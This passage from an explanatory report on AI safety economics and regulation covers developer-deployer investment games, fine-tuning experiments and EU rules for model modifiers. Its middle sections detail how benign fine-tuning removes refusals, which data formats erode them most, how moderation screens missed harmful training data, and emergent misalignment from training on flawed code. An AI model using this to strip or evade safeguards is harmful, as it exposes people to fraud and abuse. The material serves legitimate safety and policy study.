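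The condition overstates the developer's incentive to cut off a customer because it counts the whole of H as avoidable. Scam messages that are already out can still surface after the account has closed. If the chance of exposure is 8% with the customer and 5% without it, cutting the customer off removes only three percentage points of risk. That reduces the expected loss by $3 million, so the developer keeps a $5 million customer. However, cutting off one deployer can also deter others if they hear about it, which private arbitration and unpublished enforcement make less likely.

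Monitoring costs money too. If q is 8% for a customer and cutting it off would remove the whole risk, catching a breach saves the developer $3 million on balance. If checking this customer's traffic costs $30,000 a year, the check pays only if the chance of a breach is above 1%. Economists call this kind of problem the inspection game, and it also arises in tax audits and arms control. If every deployer complied, the developer would have no financial reason to keep checking, and once it stopped, some deployers would have a reason to cheat. Some misuse therefore persists unless the developer monitors for other reasons, such as a legal duty.

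### Two firms building one product

The developer and the deployer both spend money on making the product safer, and each can leave the work to the other. A compliance condition omits this because it treats safety as a rule that the deployer obeys or breaks. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) is the starting point for modelling this shared spending. In its game, one firm produces a general-purpose model and another adapts it to a particular field. The second firm could be a deployer or a modifier, and "deployer" covers both below.

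In the game, the firms first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then pays to bring the model up to some level of performance, and the deployer can pay to improve it further before the product goes to market. In one of the paper's examples, the firms agree that the developer gets 80% of revenue. The developer brings performance to 21, the deployer raises it to 25, and the product earns 25, of which the developer gets 20 and the deployer 5. Each firm's profit is its share minus its own costs.

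One solves the game backward, starting with the deployer, which moves last and does what suits it best given the model it has received. The developer anticipates that choice when deciding how much to invest, and both anticipate these choices when they negotiate the split. Laufer and colleagues find that a potential deployer always either contributes, investing in the model before selling it; free-rides, selling the model without improving it; or abstains, leaving the model alone. For a wide range of costs and revenues, one can predict which it will do from its initial revenue and costs and how quickly each would change with a first small improvement.

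A company that adds its own message filter to a drafting tool is a contributor, while one that only puts its logo on someone else's chatbot is a free-rider. The game also explains why a developer shares revenue even with a deployer that has much higher costs. The deployer can refuse the deal, and if it is the only one in its field, the product never reaches that field.

### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

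The 2023 game is about performance. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator, who sets a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the deployer's finished product, or both. In this game, a weak minimum for the deployer alone can leave the product less safe than no minimum would.

In a version of the model where safety is the only attribute, revenue equals the final level of safety, as if customers paid more for a safer product, and the two firms split that revenue equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each extra bit costs more than the last. If the developer adds x and the deployer adds y, the developer's payoff is (x + y)/2 − x² and the deployer's is (x + y)/2 − y².

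Without rules, each firm adds safety until a further increase would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue, which happens when it has contributed 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.45, below the 0.50 it already reaches. The developer can then stop investing, because the deployer must bring the product to 0.45 by itself or give up the business. The deployer complies because doing so still earns it a small profit. The developer earns half of 0.45, or 0.225, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. Safety falls to 0.45, and the deployer's payoff falls from 0.1875 to 0.0225.

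The trick works only because the floor forces the deployer to make up any shortfall in safety work. Without the floor, a deployer that received a model with no safety work would still have added only 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125.

The same formulas give the outcome under other rules:

| Floor | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
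|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.45 on the deployer | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.60 on the deployer | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.30 on the developer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| 0.30 on the developer, 0.60 on the deployer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 on the developer, 1.00 on the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

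A safety floor imposed on the deployer alone backfires only between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer would earn too little by doing nothing, so it carries on as before. Above 0.50, the rule raises safety, but the developer keeps nearly all the remaining profit. The range also depends on the revenue split. The floor starts to backfire at 0.45 if the developer takes 20% of revenue and at about 0.30 if it takes 80%. A developer with a strong bargaining position is therefore most likely to exploit a weak rule imposed on its customers.

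Floors on both firms do better because the deployer can't otherwise be trusted to keep its side of a deal. If each firm adds 0.30 of safety, both earn 0.21, more than the 0.1875 they get without rules. But a voluntary agreement to do this fails because the deployer moves last. Once it holds a model with 0.30 of safety in it, it can add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.30 and earn 0.2125. The developer would then get 0.185, less than if it had never made the deal, so it foresees this and doesn't make the extra effort. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma and describe the pair of floors as a commitment device. They suggest that this might explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

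### From regulation to contract terms

A licence can also set a floor on safety work. In the version of their paper accepted for a 2025 conference, Laufer and colleagues note that their floors can be read as richer contracts between the two firms. Under revenue-sharing alone, each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only part of the benefit. A contract that also required a minimum from each firm could in principle fix this without a regulator.

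Standard licence terms, however, mostly put duties on the deployer, such as having a qualified person review high-risk recommendations. That resembles the case in which backfiring occurs, with two differences. First, backfiring needs a floor that the deployer meets. If nobody checks whether the reviewer exists, the developer can't count on the deployer to make up for a weaker model. Second, a developer that could enforce a floor of its own choosing would not choose a weak one. In the equal-split game, its profit peaks with a floor of 1.125 on the deployer. It would add 0.375 itself, make the deployer add 0.75, and keep the entire joint profit of about 0.42. Safety would more than double. A deployer with another model to turn to would refuse such terms, which is another way V limits what a developer can demand.

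### How general the result is

Both versions of the paper also cover a game in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. The earlier version gives a general proof of backfiring only for the game with safety alone. The conference version extends the proof to both investments, showing that some weak floor on the deployer backfires whenever costs are quadratic, as in the example, and both firms would invest in both performance and safety without a floor. If customers don't pay for safety, the firms invest nothing in it without a floor, so a floor can't make things worse. Floors on both firms can also backfire if the rules place most of the burden on the deployer, but a floor on the developer alone never does.

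Floors can also backfire when the firms renegotiate their split after learning the rules. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 games with this kind of bargaining, using three methods to choose the split. The first chose the split with the largest total profit, the second the largest product of the two profits, and the third the best deal for whichever firm did worse. Some combination of floors backfired under each method.

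The proof shows that each of these games has a harmful floor, but not how much harm it does. In the paper's one-attribute example, where the firms choose the split that maximises their total profit, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, a change a regulator would hardly notice. A rule well above what the market already delivers can't backfire, so the practical danger comes from rules that require roughly what firms already do. Regulators often write such rules because companies object to them least.

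The mathematics also covers only one deployer. The authors ask what competition between several would do to the result, and leave the question open.

### Tsoy's market of competing deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer supplying several competing deployers. The paper's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The chatbot lowers the agencies' ordinary costs but exposes them to these new losses.

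Events follow a fixed order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to pay for, measured by the amount of data it collects.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for access.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

Tsoy models the last step as Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms choose how much to sell and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. A number between 0 and 1 sets how similar the deployers' products are. The fees are set by Nash-in-Nash bargaining, in which each deployer negotiates separately and takes the other deals as given. Each fee gives the developer a fixed fraction of the extra profit the deployer makes from having access, and that fraction measures the developer's bargaining power.

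Safety data reduce the cost of accidents, with diminishing returns. A deployer's cost per unit sold is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the deployer's own data and n the developer's, including a small allowance for the safety the model starts with. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because general data help less with a travel agency's particular problems than the agency's own. The number b measures how much an unsafe model costs the deployer, β how quickly extra data reduce that cost, and a covers what no amount of data can remove.

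Each deployer has a target for the combined total, k + n^ρ, and adds whatever is needed to reach it after the developer's contribution. With a target of 20 and a developer's contribution worth 5, the deployer adds 15. If the developer's contribution is worth 25, the deployer adds nothing and benefits from the extra 5.

### Too little from the developer, more from deployers

One developer's safety data help every deployer. The developer gains from supplying them because it can charge a higher fee for a safer model, even if nobody blames it for an accident. But it collects only part of the benefit in fees, so it may invest less in safety data than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

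Invented numbers in Tsoy's formulas illustrate the size of the gap. Ten deployers each have a target of 20, every unit of data costs $1, ρ is 0.5, and each deployer pays a flat subscription that gives the developer half of the benefit. The industry would be best off if the developer supplied 25 units, worth 5 to each deployer, but the developer supplies 6.25, worth 2.5 to each. Going from 6.25 to 25 would cost the developer $18.75 and save the deployers $25 in total, but the developer would recover only $12.50 in higher fees.

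In this example every deployer still reaches 20, so the shortfall makes no product less safe, but the industry wastes money because ten firms separately do work that the developer could have done once. Final safety depends on the developer only if its data alone exceed the deployers' target, which is more likely when it has many customers. In that case Tsoy finds two opposing forces, which may leave the developer below or above the level that would maximise industry profit.

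Charging deployers per token (a small chunk of text) also reduces the developer's gain from safety, because it makes each additional use more expensive and deployers sell less. In the example, the developer would supply about 4.1 units of safety instead of 6.25.

Deployers err in the other direction, investing more in safety than the level that maximises the industry's profit. A deployer with a safer product has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, but they have only moved from one firm to another. With ten deployers, a similarity of 0.5 and β equal to 1, each aims for twice the industry's profit-maximising level. With two deployers, the excess is about 15%.

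Tsoy's main benchmarks are industry profit and "market welfare", which adds consumers' gains from buying the products but omits the harm accidents do to them. The result therefore doesn't show that deployers invest more than is best for society. In the ten-deployer example, the deployers' target also exceeds the level that maximises market welfare, but counting the harm could reverse that.

More competition can also reduce safety, because each additional rival leaves every deployer with less business over which to spread the cost of safety work. If the number of deployers in the example rises from two to ten and the market stays the same size, each deployer's safety target falls by about a third, even though it now exceeds the industry's preferred level by more.

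### Rules and liability in Tsoy's model

In Tsoy's model, a required minimum on the total amount of data has no effect if deployers already aim to exceed it. If a regulator requires 15 units and deployers already aim for 20, nobody changes anything. If it requires 30, deployers add more data and the developer supplies at least as much as before. A minimum on the developer alone never reduces the total either. However, very strict rules can make the AI model unprofitable, so that deployers stop using it or the developer leaves the market.

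A regulator can also raise the cost of accidents through fines, which increases b. With β equal to 1, doubling b raises the deployers' target by about 41%. But if only one in four accidents comes to light and costs the deployer anything, b is effectively a quarter as large and the target falls by half. Traceability therefore matters for ordinary carelessness as well as for deliberate misuse.

In the basic model, only deployers pay for accidents. In an extension, Tsoy makes the developer liable too. If the law moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same, and the developer passes the cost on through higher fees. For example, a deployer that pays $30 in fees and expects $10 in accident costs might, after the change, pay $34 in fees and expect $6 in accident costs, for the same total of $40. If the law adds new liability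 on top of the old, safety investment may rise because accidents cost more, or fall because the whole business earns less.

The result rests on two assumptions that matter for licensing. First, when the developer becomes liable, Tsoy has the two firms bargain over both the fee and the deployer's safety investment. A contract can then set the deployer's effort, which removes the problem of hidden action. A developer can't make that bargain if it can't see whether the deployer has turned off its filter. Second, every deployer in the model can pay for the accidents it causes. If a deployer can't, shifting liability to the developer makes the developer pay for harm it otherwise wouldn't, which gives it a new reason to choose its customers carefully.

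### Why the two models disagree about weak rules

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier work using simplified quadratic costs and not modelling competition or bargaining directly. This is right about costs but not quite right about bargaining, since Laufer and colleagues do let the firms bargain over the split. The models differ in when the firms bargain and what they bargain about.

The two models differ on how a deployer reacts when the developer does less safety work. In the equal-split game without rules, the deployer adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so if the developer does 0.10 less, the product is 0.10 less safe. A safety floor makes the deployer fill the gap, which gives the developer a new opportunity to save money. Tsoy's deployers aim for a total level of safety, so they fill the gap even without a floor. The developer can already leave work to them, so a weak floor gives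 it no new opportunity.

The timing of the price agreement matters as much. In the earlier game, the firms fix their shares of revenue before either invests, so a developer that underinvests in safety leaves the deployer to bear the cost. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the developer has invested. A deployer with higher safety costs gains less from access and pays a lower fee, so the developer bears part of the cost of underinvesting.

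Changing the timing alone prevents backfiring. In this version, costs are still quadratic, but the firms negotiate a flat fee after the developer has invested and split the benefit equally. Without rules, the developer adds 0.25 and the deployer, which now keeps all the revenue from its own improvements, adds 0.50. Safety is 0.75 and the developer earns 0.1875. With a floor of 0.70 on the deployer, a developer that added nothing would get half of a joint profit of 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21, or 0.105. That is less than 0.1875, so the developer keeps investing and safety stays at 0.75.

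Neither paper tests its assumptions against data, and real deployers probably include both kinds. A bank that tests every product against a fixed internal standard behaves like Tsoy's deployers. A small app company that buys a standard filter and never measures the underlying model behaves more like the deployer in the earlier game. It also pays a list price that it can't renegotiate when a new version refuses fewer dangerous requests. The warning about weak rules deserves more weight for such companies, which are also the deployers that a developer knows least about.

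### What the models leave out

In both formal models the deployer wants safety, because it brings in revenue in the backfiring game and saves money in Tsoy's. This assumption fits accidents such as bad legal advice, which embarrass the travel agency as well as harming its customer. It doesn't fit the scammer's subscription, where the customer is paying for the misuse and the app company earns more by tolerating it. For misuse of that kind, the compliance condition is a better guide than either game, although it doesn't predict how much safety work the firms do.

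This difference also changes the effect of rival models. Tsoy finds that rival developers and open-weight models lower the fees a developer can charge, but don't change how much the deployers that keep using its model invest in safety, because those deployers want to protect themselves from accidents whoever supplies the model. Rivals are more likely to weaken compliance with a usage policy, because a deployer that wants to break the terms complies only to keep its access, and that access is less valuable when it can switch to another model. In Tsoy's framework, a deployer that switches to an open-weight model may also end up with a less safe product, because it loses the benefit of the developer's continuing safety work.

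Neither game allows for a firm that pretends to comply. In the backfiring game, any breach of the floor is punished, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits good enough and fines large enough to make cheating pointless. Those are strong assumptions for duties that deployers carry out on their own premises, such as human review.

The models also mostly leave out people outside the transaction. The phone owner who receives the scam text buys nothing from the developer or the app company, and a firm that maximises profit counts that person's loss only if a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes it pay. Tsoy includes harm in an extension, but only harm to the firms' own consumers. Counting this harm is a reason for more safety work, but safety work also lowers costs and so increases sales. If each sale carries some harm that no training can remove, more sales mean more of that harm,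 and the best level of investment may be lower than it first appeared.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model is about frequent, modest errors that become rarer with more training data, and its approximations require safety costs to stay small compared with the business as a whole, so it doesn't cover a rare disaster that would bankrupt every firm in the chain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a risk that neither game covers, from AI agents that act with little supervision. Their work is becoming cheap to produce but remains expensive for people to check, and a firm can profit from deploying them unchecked while others bear the risk.

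For open-weight models, and for developers that let customers fine-tune, the biggest omission may be that downstream changes can reduce safety. In both games, the downstream firm can only add to the safety the developer has built in or leave it unchanged. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning for better performance can degrade safety, but they leave the matter for further work. If a modifier's training removed 0.10 of the developer's 0.25, the developer would have paid for protection that its customer then destroyed, perhaps unintentionally. The developer would also have less reason to build in that protection. Measuring how much safety ordinary fine-tuning removes requires experiments.

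## Experiments on fine-tuned models, and the rules for those who modify them

Since 2023, researchers have measured how much fine-tuning weakens safeguards by training models on harmless data and counting how many harmful requests they answer before and after. The models often answer more afterward.

### Hosted and downloaded models

A customer that fine-tunes a hosted model never handles the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes four steps: the customer collects example prompts with the answers it wants, uploads them, starts a training job on one of OpenAI's base models and evaluates the result. The app company with the letter-drafting tool might upload 2,000 requests from small businesses, each paired with a letter that its staff had polished. OpenAI would train a copy of the base model on these pairs and run it on its own servers, where OpenAI can check the data and the trained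 model.

With an open-weight model, the app company does the training itself. It chooses every setting, such as how far each training step moves the weights, and nobody else has to see the data or approve the result. But Williams and colleagues note that a modifier that holds the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its changes than one that works through an API.

### The 2023 experiment

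Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from downloaded weights. Their harmless data included Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images. They trained each model on the data once, using the officially recommended settings for Llama.

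They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
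| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the most harmful score, 5, to about 105 of 330 requests, up from about 18. The rate before fine-tuning varies between datasets because each came with its own system prompt, which stayed the same before and after training.

Fine-tuning weakened safeguards unevenly, with fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the worst-affected categories. A drafting tool trained only on honest business letters could therefore become more likely to write a fake bank alert. Llama also lost more of its safeguards when Qi and colleagues changed the weights in bigger steps or averaged over fewer examples at a time, so a careless modifier can do more damage than a careful one with the same data.

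*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews research in which deliberate attempts to remove safeguards worked much better than these accidents, and some also got past the checks on training data.

### Why so little training is enough

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can collapse a model's safeguards while only mildly reducing its general usefulness. A company that checks only whether its tuned model still does its job would probably approve one that had lost its safeguards. Qi and colleagues had also found in 2023 that tuned models could lose their safeguards but keep their abilities on ordinary tasks.

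The content of the examples matters as well as their number. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Llama-2-7b-chat lost some of its safeguards after training on school maths problems. Another study it cites compared harmless examples and found that those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken safeguards the most. Many business documents use similar formats. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in models that process audio.

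Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small fraction of the model's parameters. A model may also return easily to behavior it learned in its original training, which used far more data than its safety training did. The similarity between the fine-tuning examples and the safety training data may matter too.

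Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the internal features that mark a request as harmful largely intact, but disrupts the pathway that turns those features into a refusal. As evidence, they show that a few safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) are enough to restore refusals. If fine-tuning had erased the features, a few examples should not be enough. This suggests that a well-meaning modifier can easily repair the damage once someone notices it.

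### When a narrow task changes behaviour broadly

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. A deployer that means no harm might train on such data by accident. For example, a software firm that tunes a model on its own old code could include flaws that nobody had noticed.

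The risk to an ordinary firm is unclear. The training code in the experiment was consistently flawed, while a company's archive is mostly sound, so a few bad files might not have the same effect. Still, the result shows that testing a tuned model only on the task it was tuned for can miss a serious change in its behavior on other tasks.

*Safety Offset Learning* cites Cloud and colleagues (2025), who found that behavioural traits can pass from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to those traits. A deployer that uses one model to write training examples for another may therefore pass on unwanted traits along with the intended skill.

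### What the hosted services check

Hosted services can check the data before training, adjust the training itself, or test the finished model. According to Microsoft's documentation of March 2025, Azure screens the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail this screen. Azure then tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

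Data screening does little to help well-meaning customers, because harmless data contains nothing to flag. It also performed poorly on openly harmful data in 2023. When Qi and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests and their answers, OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and its fine-tuning service let all 100 examples through. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged every one, so better screening was possible even then. Qi and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publication, and its current checks may be considerably stricter.

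Adding safety examples to the customer's data only partly prevents the rise in harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data, its harmful-answer rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 safety examples mixed in, the rate after training was 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%.

Guo and colleagues tested two changes to the training method, LoRA and ASAM. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. ASAM steers training towards solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Both reduced the early collapse, but the protection weakened with more fine-tuning.

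Testing the finished model looks like the most useful check for accidental damage. The test doesn't depend on knowing which examples caused the problem, and the damage shows up when someone simply sends the model harmful requests. The host can run the test automatically and withhold a model that fails.

Strict checks can also block honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected clean, rule-abiding training data as unsafe. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's tests even though its training dataset had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. These are individual complaints, and outsiders can't check the data. But if blocks look arbitrary, customers learn little from them about how to make their models safer.

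OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to a notice that a customer quotes in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and nobody can after that. Their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base model. The software company Tessl (2026) says on its blog that Google still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini on Vertex AI, and that customers can tune Claude through Bedrock.

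Ending fine-tuning removes the risk on OpenAI's servers. Some customers will manage with better prompts. Others have said on OpenAI's forum that prompts aren't enough, including one who tunes a model to give a fictional character a consistent personality. If such customers turn to open-weight models, they will do the same training without data screening or required tests.

### What the experiments can't show

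None of these experiments shows how often real deployers weaken their models. Researchers choose the dataset and train the model themselves, and no comparable study follows a sample of companies as they fine-tune theirs. Many firms may already add safety examples or test for harmful answers before release, while others may never check.

The measures also differ from harm in practice, because a harmful answer in a benchmark counts the same whether or not it would help anyone do damage. Qi and colleagues call their assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual". They tested the model alone, but a deployed product may have a separate filter that reads prompts and answers, and fine-tuning does not change that filter. On a hosted service, the developer can also monitor the tuned model's traffic. Weakened refusals matter most where they are the only safeguard, as they often are when someone runs an open-weight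 model at home.

The figures in the table may also not carry over to current models, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 date from 2023. The newer studies suggest that the weakness persists, but the rates for a frontier model with today's checks could be much lower.

Outside the laboratory, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm caused by modifiers. They suggest that it is hard to prove that a modification caused a harm, and that reporters describe the misuse without asking which model was used or whether someone had modified it. They think it plausible that modified image models made some of the sexual deepfakes in the news. The small number of proven cases could therefore mean that modifiers have caused few harms, or that nobody has traced the harms to them.

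### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer. All providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations.

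The Act doesn't say when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

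Most modifiers fall far short of this threshold. Suppose a developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so a modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At 500 tokens each, the 100 examples in Guo and colleagues' experiment would total 50,000 tokens, or one hundred-millionth of that amount. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and expects the number to grow as modifiers use more computing power.

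Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines include a fallback. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. This fallback can be stricter than the usual threshold. If a developer used 10^26 FLOP, the usual threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but a modifier that can't estimate the developer's compute becomes a provider at a tenth of that amount.

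A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties, such as testing and incident reporting.

A high threshold spares a modifier who adds 2,000 business letters from filing the same papers as a company that trained a frontier model, and regulators couldn't supervise hundreds of thousands of modified models anyway. The Commission also reasons that more computing usually means a bigger change. But the experiments show that the amount of computing is a poor guide to lost safeguards, and it isn't a very good guide to new abilities either. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues (2023) on cheap ways to improve a finished model. Most of them raised benchmark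 scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

The legal test is still whether the change is significant, and the one-third mark is only an indication. A regulator could in principle argue that a small modification had greatly increased systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes this look unlikely, since it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass the one-third mark. It also says the guidelines aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

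For hosted fine-tuning, a footnote in the guidelines may matter more than the threshold. Under that footnote, whether the developer or the customer counts as the model's modifier depends on the case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. When a customer tunes a model through an API, the developer keeps the weights, so the developer could remain the responsible provider however much the customer's data changed the model.

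A modifier below the threshold still has duties if it builds the model into a product, because the Act also regulates AI systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new ban on systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers companies that put a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against such images, and they have until 2 December 2026 to comply. A firm could break this rule with very little computing if fine-tuning removed its image generator's refusals.

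The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies. The office expects to use its formal powers when those discussions don't achieve enough. It is unlikely to prioritize small modifiers.

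### Duties on modifiers, duties on developers, or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three policies for the risks that modifiers create. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, or require developers to reduce the risks of later modification. The third option is to pass no new rules, and instead publish voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law, which lets victims sue for harm, applies to modifiers.

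Direct duties can reach modifiers of open-weight models, whom the developer can't supervise. A regulator could require them to test a modified model for dangerous new abilities or to report incidents. But modifiers range from individuals to multinationals, and one set of rules would suit few of them. A small firm may not know enough about the original model to recognise what it has changed. Lost refusals are easier to find than new abilities, since Qi and colleagues needed only 330 requests and another model as a judge. A short test for them would be a reasonable minimum. If only modifiers have duties, and those duties are light, the backfiring result suggests that developers might do less themselves.

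Duties on developers suit hosted fine-tuning well because the developer already runs the training, has more money and expertise than most of its customers, and can build one safety test for all of them. Williams and colleagues warn that developers can't predict every modification, and that a regulator might be unable to step in when a developer's measures fail. Developers may also restrict more than they need to. Making them answer for every tuned model would give them a good reason to stop offering the service, and customers would then lose both the service and its safety checks. With open weights, the developer has to act before release, for example by making safeguards harder to remove or by not releasing the model.

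Relying on tort law would keep the rules narrow and leave decisions about precautions to the firms that know their own products, but it works only if a victim can identify who caused the harm. Qi and colleagues describe a developer that builds in safeguards and a customer that removes them, accidentally or on purpose, before deploying the model. They argue that fine-tuning may break the causal link to the developer, and that it was unclear whether anyone would be liable under the law at the time. Their example is an education company that tunes a model for a school tutoring app. They conclude that the company should invest in safety itself and not assume that the original safeguards remain.

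Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers, and include modification risks in any rules for developers. They recommend targeted duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This seems right for hosted models, where a duty on the developer covers most customers with little burden, but open-weight models remain the hard case.

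Qi and colleagues suggest using the licence for that case. Its terms could require anyone who releases a tuned version to pass safety checks chosen by the developer, or to mix safety examples into the training data. This would put little burden on the developer and would cover modifiers far below the EU's threshold. But it depends on the licence being passed on with the weights and on somebody noticing when a modifier skips the checks.

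## What happens to open-weight licence terms downstream

An open-weight model's licence has to bind the people who download the model from its developer and also those who get a copy, or a modified version, from somebody else. Developers use two kinds of clause for this. A behavioural-use clause forbids particular uses, such as surveillance. A pass-on clause requires anyone who shares the model to impose the same terms on the next user, and is the open-weight counterpart of a flow-down clause in an API contract.

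### How a licence tries to follow the weights

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover the versions of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, that came before Gemma 4. Anyone who shares one of these models must include Google's restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement with the recipient, and must provide a copy of Google's terms. Sharing includes offering the model as an online service, so the duty applies even to a company that keeps the weights on its own servers. The same rules cover derivatives, including models trained on Gemma's answers to perform like Gemma. They don't cover the answers themselves, such as a letter that Gemma drafted.

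Google forbids illegal uses of Gemma and the uses on a separate list. The February 2024 version of that list, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, also forbids letting others use Gemma in those ways. Google can change the list at any time. Google may end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", which it could do only for models on its own servers.

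Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are a family of licences that any developer can adopt. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, interviewed four people who had released AI projects under them. A common theme was that they wanted to share their work but worried about how others would use it. RAIL licences grew from 1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, but ranked fourth by downloads, behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

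*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a RAIL licence that ends if the user, or a third party under the user's control, does something it forbids, such as predicting who will commit crimes or predicting people's health to set insurance prices. A stranger who downloads a modified copy of the model is hardly under the modifier's control, so the terms have to be passed on with the copy.

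Meta's licence for Llama 2 also restricted how people could use the model. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses across this licence and six others, and found that almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Other terms protected Meta. According to Gorwa and Veale, users lost the licence if they used the model to improve another model or brought a copyright claim against Meta over Llama.

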